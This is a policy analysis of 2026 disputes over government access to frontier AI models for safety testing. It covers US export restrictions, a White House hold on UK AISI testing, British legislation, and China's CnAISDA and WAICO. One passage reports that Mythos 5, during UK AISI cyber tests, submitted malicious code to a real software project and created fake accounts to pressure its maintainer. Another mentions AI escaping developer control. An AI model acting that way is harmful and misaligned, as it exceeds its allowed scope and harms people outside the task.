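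A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have repaired those flaws, so even a short delay in access can help. The law firm Mayer Brown doubted parts of the legal reasoning but accepted that public evidence supported the concern about foreign military intelligence. However, the shutdown also took the model away from people repairing flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter against the restrictions for that reason.

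Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that officials had provided only verbal evidence, that the weakness was narrow, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It argued that applying the government's standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a large financial interest in getting its products back on sale, but it also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

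Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked for the evidence on June 18. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they also asked who had run the technical tests, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. Kessler later told Congress that CAISI, not the export bureau, assesses such risks.

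Chatham House, a London think tank, was more concerned about the effect on other countries. Its *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile and argued that shutting out foreign AI institutes and allies would not prepare the United States for a global crisis involving AI, and would weaken the evidence and trust needed to handle one. This criticism is strongest for an institute like UK AISI, which had already handled both models under Anthropic's terms. Letting a few of its testers continue would have added little risk. The criticism applies less to Fable 5's millions of ordinary users, whom nobody had vetted.

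Some observers thought Europeans were reading too much into the order. The law professor Christakis argued in *The Anthropic episode* that it might have been a disproportionate response to a real security concern but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against allies. The first few days fit that view, since American customers lost the models too, but later decisions fit it less well. The exclusion of allies may have begun as a side effect, but it was a choice by June 26, when the department restored access only to American organisations even though it had heard Britain's request and knew how to approve organisations by name.

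A paper from the University of Surrey recommended that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. UK AISI's arrangement with Anthropic could not protect its access in June, because a company cannot guarantee access that its own government forbids. An agreement between governments might at least require notice or consultation before a cut-off, though the United States would probably insist on an exception for emergencies.

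American officials may not need another formal order to limit allied access. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that had lost two products overnight would have good reason to comply with an informal request. The White House made such a request about UK AISI that autumn.

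## The White House hold on British testing, September and October 2026

By September 9, 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its most restricted model, without first giving it to UK AISI. The institute had tested Mythos 5 before its June launch, and the 5.1 release was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. No known law or order required either company to agree.

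### How the hold became public

Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners. American officials therefore probably had a say in who received the model before anyone reported a request about British testers. OpenAI was still cooperating with UK AISI around that time. The institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

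On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Prime Minister Andy Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations in New York the same day. On September 24, Politico reported the request and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on September 25 (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply to questions.

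Anthropic had by then declined twice in a month to submit a model for British testing, as Kelly wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The reports describe what the White House asked of OpenAI but not how the company responded.

### The American reasons

A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons for the hold. The first was that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and the second was that the developers are American. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

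The security argument makes sense for Mythos 5.1 because only a limited group had the model, so a delay could allow time for repairs, as officials had argued in June. The argument is weaker for the models launched on September 22. If ordinary customers could already use them, keeping them from a few government testers protected very little, unless the testers would have received versions with fewer safeguards.

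The companies' nationality explains why the White House could influence them, but not what harm a British test would do. The claim about existing policy is also hard to reconcile with UK AISI's access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June. Perhaps the policy required only that American agencies test the models first, which would have left time for a British test before launch. Or the policy may have begun with the testing framework that the White House completed in August and never published.

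American officials could have made a stronger case by citing an accident at UK AISI. In July, the institute discovered that models in its cyber tests had acted against real people unconnected to the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. Nobody was harmed, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and the institute has since tightened its security and monitoring. The official's reported reasons did not include this incident, but Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the request came while the White House was weighing the cyber risks of more capable models.

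### Whether the June order explains the hold

The executive order of June 2 lets the US government see certain models up to 30 days before "other trusted partners". The hold differs from that rule in several ways, though an American official could describe it as an application of the rule.

| | June order | September request, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Those the NSA's director designates | "Every new frontier model" |
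| American head start | Up to 30 days | Until the US review is finished, with no stated limit |
| Foreign institutes | Not mentioned | UK AISI has to wait |
| Choice of early partners | Developer and government together | The White House asks the developer to leave one out for now |
| Officials responsible | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | Apparently, since nobody reported a legal order |

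Mythos 5.1 is the clearest example of the difference. The government's period of exclusive access ended once a set of American organisations had the model. UK AISI was still waiting because it was not among the chosen partners, and the order sets no time limit on that kind of wait. The hold therefore fits the spirit of the order, which gives Americans access first, but the 30-day rule does not explain it.

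Even a strict 30-day rule could leave UK AISI little or no time to test a model before launch. If a developer finishes a model 40 days before its planned launch and American agencies use their full 30 days, the institute has ten days left. If the developer finishes only 30 days before launch, the institute doesn't get access until the public does. In 2024, the two governments avoided this problem by testing at the same time.

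### What UK AISI could still test

Stan reported that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model. Outsiders know little else about what the institute lost. In January, when a member of Parliament asked which companies had provided their latest models before release, the minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Hansard. Withholding this information protects developers' release plans, but it also lets a developer stop cooperating without the public noticing.

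During the hold, the institute could still test open-weight models and, like any customer, models already on sale. It could also keep studying models it had received earlier. On October 23, it published a long investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in July. The investigation included tests of newer Claude models. Reports of the hold named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so Google DeepMind may have kept sharing models. In July, AI minister Kanishka Narayan had told Parliament that Google DeepMind was among the companies giving the institute early access, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

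But testing a model after launch is a poor substitute for testing it before. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri credited the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing. A developer that learns of a weakness before launch can fix it before anyone exploits it, while after launch attackers may get to it first. Testers who use the released model as paying customers also have to work with its ordinary safeguards switched on.

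### Why the White House dropped the request

On October 11, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Developers could again give the institute early access "without running afoul" of the administration, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of the story carried by The Straits Times. The account gives no reason for the change, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

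One possible explanation for the end of the hold is that American agencies finished their reviews, although the Telegraph described a reversed decision, not a completed review. Another is that British lobbying worked, after failing in June. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the outcome "a big win for the UK", but that does not prove that British pressure caused it.

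Reuters favoured the third explanation, that the American attitude to international work on AI safety had softened. Trump had repeatedly dismissed binding safety requirements for developers, but on October 9 his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The administration may have seen more value in a second team of testers as it began to ask more of developers. The timing fits this explanation, but no direct evidence supports it.

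The length of the hold is also uncertain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that the White House restored access after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. If the same request led to the treatment of Mythos 5.1, the hold lasted at least 32 days. The reversal only allowed developers to share their models, and each company could still decide whether to do so. Nothing reported in the published accounts would prevent the White House from making the same request again.

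### Why an informal request was enough

UK AISI depends on the developers' goodwill, and the developers depend far more on the US government than on the British one. Anthropic had particular reason to be careful after the June export order. A company that disappoints the White House could lose government contracts or face another licence requirement, while one that disappoints UK AISI loses some free expert testing and perhaps some reputation. American officials therefore hardly need to threaten developers to get their cooperation.

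The hold was also harder to challenge than the June order because it was informal. The Commerce Department's letter cited legal powers, so a customer could sue and members of Congress could ask for the evidence. The White House published no text in September, so the British government had no official terms to dispute.

The hold differs from originator control because the US government had not produced what it was withholding. The models belonged to private companies, and the results of any British test would have belonged partly to Britain. The White House kept Britain from producing findings by asking the developers to wait, which required no classification marking. Britain's membership in the Five Eyes did not protect it, because the alliance's rules cover intelligence that governments hold.

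### British legislation

MPs were already discussing compulsory testing when the hold became public. On September 22, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited the main developers to a hearing and asked whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent tests, or whether "pre-release safety testing [should] be legally mandatory" (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). The next day, Narayan (2026) wrote from the Cabinet Office to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

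The hearing was on October 13, two days after the reversal and the same day Britain renewed its AI partnership with Canada. MPs asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind how they work with UK AISI, and the institute appeared on a later panel, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

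*Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of November 18, lists ten gaps in British AI policy. The second is the lack of statutory powers to access models. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

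Labour had already promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, as Ritchie recalled in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. The government later told MPs that it would put the institute on a statutory footing and soon consult on legislation. But this was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Such a law would have given the institute a firmer place in government but still left Anthropic free to withhold Mythos 5.1.

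By October 2025, ministers sounded less committed. When an MP asked about the effect of making pre-release tests compulsory, Narayan said that the institute worked with developers voluntarily and had tested more than 30 models (Hansard). In July 2026, Narayan said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach.

A law compelling access would be difficult to enforce because, as the committee itself pointed out, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. Parliament could get around this by requiring companies to let the institute test a model before they sell it in Britain. But that requirement would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to American organisations, and the models that governments worry about most often have the fewest customers.

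A British law would also work better against an American request than against an American order. If the White House asks Anthropic to wait, the company can answer that British law requires it to submit the model. If the Commerce Department requires an export licence, as it did in June, Anthropic would have to break one country's law or leave one of the two markets, and it would almost certainly obey the American order.

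The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on the safety of the most advanced models but opposes turning UK AISI into a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted and independent technical body. A developer's engineers may talk less freely to testers who can punish their employer. Parliament could reduce this problem by giving the legal power to a separate regulator and leaving the tests to UK AISI, although developers would still know that the findings might reach the regulator.

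Other proposals for AI law would do little about access. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on September 14, called for immediate action on AI. It focused on harms such as discriminatory profiling and facial recognition without consent. These arise mostly when organisations use AI systems, so a government could act on all of them without gaining access to unreleased models.

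### The institute's letter and the case for international rules

On November 29, de Zoete and fellow director Nate Burnikell wrote to the Prime Minister. The next day, Burnham read senior MPs two passages from the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In the first, the directors warned that AI companies are speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. In the second, they said they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Neither passage mentions the hold or access to models.

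The warning still matters for access because a developer can use a powerful model in its own laboratories for months before releasing it, or never release it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, dated November 30, describes AI agents that already write code and run experiments for their developers. A right to test models shortly before release would come too late to show how a company is using them internally. The Commons committee treated the lack of controls on internal use as a separate gap in the law.

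Burnham proposed four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027: human control, transparency, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), independent experts would check whether developers manage their risks well, and might work inside the laboratories. Working there could give testers a better view than a few days with a finished model. Burnham did not say which countries' experts would do the checking. British staff inside an American laboratory would be foreign nationals under US export law, so the American government could keep them out much as it did in June.

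Outside checks also depend on what testers may publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some leading developers, including Anthropic, were worried about the pace of progress and had told the government that intervention was needed. Those developers may be willing partners, but their cooperation would still be voluntary.

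An international agreement has a clear advantage over a British law: the United States, as a party, could promise not to block allied tests. But the agreement could contain only terms that Washington accepts. The Commons committee asked for evidence on a global convention alongside its November report, and concluded that neither a treaty nor a domestic law would be enough alone.

### Doing less testing before release

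UK AISI could also become less dependent on early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute "has much to offer beyond pre-deployment testing". They want it to support British companies that check AI systems by maintaining its free testing software and helping to set requirements for systems used in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation body could then certify companies that meet those requirements. They also suggest research on how to verify developers' claims and trace the actions of AI agents. They think other countries could accept the institute as an honest broker because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

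Much of this work needs no unreleased model, so the White House could not easily interrupt it. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge drawbacks. Supporting an industry would take the institute beyond its role in security research and require a political decision to widen its mandate. It could also overstretch the institute's technical staff. And if the institute gave up early testing, Britain would learn of a dangerous capability at the same time as everyone else. That would be a considerable loss at a time when, as Burnham told MPs, public and private organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

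In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in British AI, of which £500 million would go directly to British AI companies and the rest to a plan for AI hardware (Hansard). Models from British companies would be easier to test, since no foreign government could tell the companies to wait. But the institute needs to understand the models that attackers and British businesses use, and for now most of the strongest models come from other countries.

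Many of those are Chinese models that anyone can download. The Commons committee warned that such models are easy to adopt and hard to control after release. UK AISI can test them without asking Washington, but it has to wait until they are public unless their developers agree to share them earlier.

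## China outside the network: CnAISDA and WAICO

Many of the models that UK AISI can test without asking Washington come from China, which is not a member of the Network. China took part in the first AI safety summit in 2023 and has since created two bodies. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, is a group of universities and research institutes that represents China in talks with foreign AI institutes. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in July 2026, is a treaty organisation of governments, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Neither appears to test models itself.

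### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

Britain invited China to the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 despite fierce opposition. A vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of Chinese academics, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries. The signatories resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety", as quoted in *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project.

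Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, where Zhipu AI, the developer now called Z.ai, signed safety commitments for companies. But the Chinese government did not sign the Seoul Statement of Intent, the agreement that led to the Network, and it was not among the ten founding members in San Francisco that November. A few Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings as individuals.

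Little is documented about why China was not in the network. It had no national AI institute at the time, and DigiChina concluded that this was at least part of the reason. Observers have only guessed at other reasons. Some thought that Chinese officials had been slow to set up an institute, and others that the organisers wanted only "like-minded" partners. A third guess was that Beijing feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

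The lack of an institute cannot fully explain China's absence from the Network. Australia was a founding member, although its institute was still "being established" in May 2026. China has had a declared counterpart since February 2025 and is still not a member. American policy is probably part of the reason, since NIST said in 2026 that it wanted the Network's technical practices to "counter authoritarian influence". However, that statement came more than a year after the launch and from a different administration, so it is weak evidence of what the founders intended in 2024.

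Shortly before the launch, two Chinese scholars offered another reason in *Can't leave China out of AI*, a column in the state-run China Daily. Li and Li (2024) argued that China cared about AI safety but wanted to keep its distance from Western-centred efforts to set global norms. They pointed to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which had focused on safety and governance for the first time that July, and to a Chinese-led United Nations resolution on AI that more than 140 countries had supported. Yet they ended by insisting that China "must not be excluded" from setting norms, without explaining whether it had been excluded or had stayed away by choice.

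### How CnAISDA came about

China's counterpart to the AI institutes grew out of several years of lobbying by scientists and former officials. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced its origins in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports, they found that the British and American institutes gave the Chinese experts a model. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the national institute, and some set up websites that claimed to represent it.

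CnAISDA was the eventual compromise. It made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris, with eight members:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- two research bodies linked to the industry ministry: CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) and CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development)

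The government avoided choosing a winner among existing bodies by bringing them together. Canada and France also built their institutes from several organisations. But in mid-2025 CnAISDA had no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while UK AISI had about £50 million a year. Its address and phone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English, which suggests that it was meant mainly for foreigners. Its name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

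Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not test models itself. Its leading figures are well suited to diplomacy. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, does not appear on CnAISDA's website but became its main public advocate.

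At the Paris event, CnAISDA presented six proposals. It wanted governments to negotiate on AI mainly through the United Nations, and AI institutes to discuss common risks and share good practice. It also proposed warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, and asked for the means to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models".

That last aim is hard to reconcile with China's enthusiasm for open-weight models, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Fu defended such models in an article for the South China Morning Post, accepting that they may be easier to misuse but arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 support that argument. But when testers find a dangerous ability, the developer can't remove it from copies already downloaded and can only leave it out of the next version.

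### Which Chinese bodies test models

Three of CnAISDA's members (CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and BAAI) had done substantial testing by 2025. Some of their tests resemble British and American ones, such as those that check whether a model would help somebody make dangerous chemicals. Others check for output that the Chinese government considers harmful to the country's image. Singer and colleagues found the quality of the tests hard to judge. An institute outside CnAISDA, run by the Beijing scientist Zeng Yi, also appears to evaluate Chinese models.

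The difference in subject matter partly reflects language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese officials have long used it to mean both control of political content and protection against accidents and attacks. A Chinese tester and a British tester could therefore agree to compare "safety" scores that measure different things.

The Shanghai laboratory's work has come closest to that of the Western institutes. In July 2025, it published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The two also published an analysis of the risks posed by Chinese and foreign models. Their work came closer to British and American evaluations in both the risks studied and the methods used, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an AI Frontiers article by the same three researchers.

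The laboratory even used UK AISI's Inspect software, which China's exclusion from the Network did nothing to prevent.

### What CnAISDA has done since its launch

CnAISDA's first notable activity after Paris was a renewal of Chinese companies' AI safety commitments. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry had published the original commitments in December 2024, signed by 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. They closely followed the commitments from Seoul. Companies renewed them under CnAISDA's name in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on severe risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek was not among the signatories. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance among companies elsewhere was patchy too.

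A year later, CnAISDA turned to the subjects the Network deals with. On July 18, 2026, it held a closed meeting in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and protecting critical infrastructure. Yao presented the Tsinghua team's recent work on safety tests and automated evaluation. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory described a model for grading how mature an organisation's or system's safety measures are.

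More than 70 people attended the dialogue, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea, all of which belong to the Network. They discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what AI safety institutions should do, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The account does not show that any of the foreign attendees worked for an AI institute or that anyone exchanged unpublished results.

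CnAISDA promised to continue research on evaluation. But its members gave the technical presentations, so it still seems to bring them together more than it does research of its own.

### WAICO's members and charter

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation, WAICO, in July 2025, and China founded it a year later. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By mid-August, 38 countries had signed.

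SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists the first 37 countries to join WAICO. Kenya is the only one that is also a member of the Network. The 37 include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no members of the Five Eyes or the European Union.

Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece, examined the agreement article by article (2026). WAICO's four purposes are making AI available to all, expanding cooperation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, and dealing with AI's risks. It covers only civilian AI. Its listed functions include training, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating rules and technical standards. None of these functions would let WAICO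 inspect a model or require a developer to hand one over.

A Council of the member states makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Two thirds of the members must attend for a decision to be valid. Members try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 votes would be enough if all 26 voted. So China has no formal veto, although as host and founder it will probably have far more influence than most members.

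The agreement takes effect after only three countries ratify it. Magliveras warned that WAICO could start work with so few members that two governments would be enough for a meeting. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that China's legislature had ratified the agreement by November 2026, and that the foreign ministry said China was taking the lead in doing so. The ministry's wording suggests that other members had not yet ratified it.

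| | The Network | CnAISDA | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2026 |
| Members | Ten governments' AI institutes or offices | Eight Chinese universities and research bodies | 38 countries by August 2026 |
| Basis | A mission statement | An alliance with government support | A treaty |
| Main work | Methods for testing models | Representing China abroad | Training, technology supply and standards |
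| Model testing | Three published joint exercises | By individual members | None among its listed functions |

So far, WAICO has mostly stated an interest in safety rather than acted on it. SESEC lists three priorities for the organization: building members' AI abilities, matching supply with demand, and supporting the United Nations. The first includes joint research, but SESEC does not mention model testing. In a discussion published by CEIAS, a think tank on Asia, one contributor thought WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese and other models. That would be valuable because many of its members are likely to use Chinese models and have limited means of testing them, but it would also require WAICO to find fault with products from its host country.

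Chinese leaders make a different case for WAICO. President Xi Jinping said it answered a call from the "Global South" (developing countries) and would unite the world in developing and governing AI. At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). The Network is vulnerable to this criticism because it has no Latin American members, and its only African member, Kenya, did not run a model in any of the joint exercises.

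American officials would prefer countries to choose between American and Chinese AI initiatives. The State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 countries that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives". The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). It did not name China or WAICO, and officials had not sent it by mid-August. If the United States took the same position inside the Network, Kenya would be the obvious target, even though WAICO does not duplicate any of the Network's work.

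### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments also resumed direct talks on AI in 2026, after agreeing at a May summit in Beijing to hold a new round on safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials could presumably learn about American weaknesses in the same way.

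The first session took place in September. Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, and the Chinese side described the exchanges as candid and constructive (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time. Xi arrived in the United States that week, and the two presidents agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Beijing said on September 29 that it was willing to keep talking (Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

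The channel is meant to let each government quickly alert the other when a model from its own country is involved in a serious incident, according to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary. But in mid-November the two governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

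Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

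A warning channel requires much less trust than joint testing. Suppose a Chinese developer lost control of an AI agent that was breaking into computers abroad. Beijing could tell Washington which systems the agent was attacking and how to recognise it, without handing over the model or explaining how the company had tested it. But American officials would have little way to check the warning, and they might suspect that Beijing was disguising a deliberate attack as an accident. A shared method for testing such agents would make it easier to assess Beijing's account.

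### Experts, scientific reports and downloaded models

Scientists from the two sides were meeting well before the governments resumed talks. Yao is one of the main organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings where Chinese and Western experts have published joint warnings about the most extreme risks. Fu's centre at Tsinghua has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. These experts can speak more freely than officials but cannot commit their governments to anything.

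Some Chinese scientists have also worked on an official British project. After the Bletchley summit, Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead an international report on the state of AI safety science. Three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee the first full edition, published in January 2025. Zeng Yi sat on its expert advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it. UK AISI was one of the publishers, although it had no formal link with a Chinese institute. This was probably possible because the report reviewed existing research and needed no secret data.

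Direct contact between testers is rarer but has happened. Singapore, one of the most active members of the Network, has worked with BAAI on red teaming. UK AISI has also approached Chinese organisations, according to Singer and colleagues.

The most productive route requires no contact. American and British testers can download Chinese open-weight models and publish what they find, as they have done with DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Chinese testers can do the same with open American models, but most of the strongest American models are closed, and in June the US government showed that it could bar all foreigners from using two of them. Western institutes can therefore learn more about China's best models than Chinese testers can about America's.

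Downloading a model does not show foreign institutes what Chinese companies are building in private, whether they tested the model before release, or which dangers they noticed but did not mention. To find that out, the institutes would need help from the developers or from Beijing.

### What Chinese membership could add

At the July 2026 meeting, Yao argued that isolation cannot make AI safe, and that trust comes from open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can repeat. Fu had argued in February 2025 that the great AI powers should make room to work on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. Both argued more for cooperation in general than for membership in the Network, but their reasoning applies to membership too.

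It is most persuasive for dangers that neither government wants. A terrorist who used a model to develop a pathogen could harm people in both countries, and so could an AI system that escaped its developer's control. China's leaders have acknowledged dangers of this scale. The official summary of the Communist Party Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". The Network has not run a joint test on biological weapons, though, and admitting China would probably make its members even less willing to do so.

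Hacking is a harder case. Britain's cyber security chief has named China among the states that threaten British infrastructure. Officials in either Washington or Beijing who learn that a model can break into power stations may see it as a possible weapon as well as a danger.

China's position in open-weight models also gives it a claim to a role in setting testing standards. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, while Google's Gemma had 418 million in 2026 and Meta's Llama 227 million, according to ChinaTechNews.com, which cited figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Download counts exaggerate the number of users, since one company can download a model many times. Still, testing standards that Chinese developers ignored would miss many of the models that people run on their own computers.

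Membership would add little to what foreign institutes can learn about such a model after its release. Access before release would be far more valuable. But the Network has published no joint test of an unreleased model from any country, and CnAISDA has no known power to make a Chinese company provide one. The commitments that Chinese companies signed at home may matter more for early access than membership in the Network, if the companies keep them.

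The most practical reason to admit China to the Network is to develop common test methods. Even the three friendly institutes in the Network's first exercise got different scores for the same model. A Chinese laboratory and a Western one would almost certainly get different scores too, and each might suspect the other of bias. Chinese testers could also improve the Mandarin tests, which Singapore and Australia ran in the second exercise.

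Much of this is possible already, because the Network publishes its methods and the Shanghai laboratory uses British software. However, Chinese testers cannot go through the raw records with the other teams or influence the guidance before it comes out. Li and Li were right that China loses influence over norms by being outside the Network, but it loses less than they implied because the Network's guidance is not binding.

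### What the present members would risk

American policymakers worry that technical cooperation could improve China's ability to use AI for military or other harmful purposes. For example, a good hacking test lists what a capable attacker should be able to do, and a developer can train a model on it. Transcripts are even more sensitive than the tests.

How serious this risk is depends on what the members exchange. The Network's cyber exercises relied mostly on public challenges and on models that anyone could download, so a Chinese participant would have gained little from them. The exception is the private cyber test that France gave to Britain. French defence officials would probably not have shared it if they had expected a Chinese laboratory to see the transcripts.

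Links with the Chinese military also raise legal problems. In March 2025, the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations that it considers a security concern. The listing does not forbid conversation, but AI Frontiers noted that the limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI and that researchers were sure to become more cautious. CCID, another member of CnAISDA, has an arm that provides testing and other services to the military industry.

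Some of the Network's present members also have military ties, so such ties alone do not distinguish the Chinese bodies. Defence officials help lead France's institute, and the American one chairs a taskforce that includes the Pentagon and the NSA. The Americans are worried about which military might benefit. The problem also varies between Chinese bodies, so a rule about named organisations would make more sense than one about the whole country. Even so, DigiChina pointed out that all of CnAISDA's members are under state supervision. A foreign institute that shared a secret with one of them could not be confident that it would stay there.

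If China joined the Network, other members, who can already withhold whatever they like, would probably withhold more and move sensitive work into smaller groups. This is probably the best reason for caution. Developers might also withhold more. An American company that believes Chinese rivals are copying its models, as US security agencies claimed in September 2026, would hardly want its test results discussed with a Chinese delegation.

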